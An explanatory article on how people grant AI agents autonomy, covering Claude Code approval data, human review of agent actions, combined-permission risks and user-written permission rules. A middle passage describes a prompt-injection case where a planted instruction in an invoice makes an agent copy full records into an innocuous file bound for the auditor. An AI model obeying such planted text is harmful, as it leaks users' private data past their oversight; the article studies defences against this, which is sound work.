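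Anthropic's usage data suggests that experienced users still pay attention when they give an agent more freedom. The data comes from Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before automatic approval had a classifier checking the agent's actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions.

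Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but once they turn off the prompts they have to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if their attentiveness stayed the same. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

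The users with 750 sessions are also unusual because they had all signed up within the previous few months. They may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. The software required manual approval by default, so some of the trend may just be people learning how to change that setting.

The study also gives some evidence on whether authority follows ability. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, so something besides better models probably contributed. In a separate sample of actions by other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. If so, people sometimes give agents more freedom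 because the work is hard to check, which isn't evidence that the agents deserve it.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A ladder that grants permissions separately may not account for what they allow in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

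The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that violated the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
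| Its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*, described the effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment came from the raw invoice records and would now go to the auditor. It did better than the log, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the difference may be due to chance because the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps with each version.

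Giving people more information produced the larger improvement, partly because the two simpler versions didn't show the user's instructions, so reviewers who saw them had little chance of recognizing some of the violations. Real approval prompts often leave out the instructions too. Real users also see far fewer violations than these volunteers did, and would probably be less alert.

Hossain and colleagues also let their monitoring software block actions by itself. In 240 simulated attacks on agents running two small models, this reduced the number of attacks that led to a forbidden action from 110 to 13. The agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 206 of 240 instead of 214. In a separate test, the software detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its record of how those steps had changed the situation.

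A serious problem with granting authority for one kind of action at a time is that permitted actions can do harm in combination. Ruth's assistant might earn permission to read her files, write summaries and email her accountant by doing each without a mistake. None of those records covers copying a client's private details into a summary and emailing it. Ten permitted kinds of action give 90 ordered pairs and 720 sequences of three different actions, so testing every combination is impractical. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends checking the combined effect of permissions against rules that must always hold. Ruth's rule might be that client details never leave her own accounts, whatever steps the assistant takes.

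### Limits that need no record

Ruth can also base her assistant's authority on something other than its record:

| Basis for authority | What it limits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record of agreement | How often mistakes happen | Takes many decisions, and says little about rare ones |
| Reversibility | How long the damage lasts | Someone has to notice the mistake in time |
| Spending limit | How much money a mistake can lose | Doesn't protect privacy or reputation |
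| Written rules | Which kinds of action the agent may take | Broad rules block useful actions or leave decisions open |

A spending limit works from the first day. Going from 200 decisions without an error to 2,000 lowers the upper bound on the assistant's error rate tenfold, from 1.5% to 0.15%. Lowering the limit on each purchase from $500 to $50 gives Ruth the same tenfold reduction in the most she should expect to lose, and it takes her a minute. She also needs a limit on total spending, because an assistant limited to $50 per purchase can still spend $1,000 in 20 purchases. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework calls for limits on both individual actions and their cumulative impact.

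Written rules blocked less overreach than reviewing actions did in Ting Yan's study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, though rules seem like the most direct way for Ruth to stay in charge. Participants who reviewed every action blocked more than half of the overreach, as did those who reviewed only the actions a model sent them. The other 35 of the 113 participants wrote rules before the simulated day began and blocked only about 40%. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

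These participants left most decisions to be made during the day, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. For private information, "never" would have stopped every overreaching action without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

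It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Some people who would have refused an action had already ruled it out, which left more lenient people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain much of the difference in spending, because 31 of the 35 chose "ask" for it. They approved $12 of unrequested travel insurance 61% of the time, compared with 35% among people who reviewed everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The difference between this group and the group helped by a model was less certain than the difference between this group and the one that reviewed everything.

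The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time once setup was included, though they probably would over months of use. Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them, and using repeated approvals to propose narrower rules. If Ruth keeps approving messages to her brother, the assistant could offer a rule that covers only him. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue more than preference, so the assistant should make that offer when she has time to consider it, rather than at the end of a long run of prompts.
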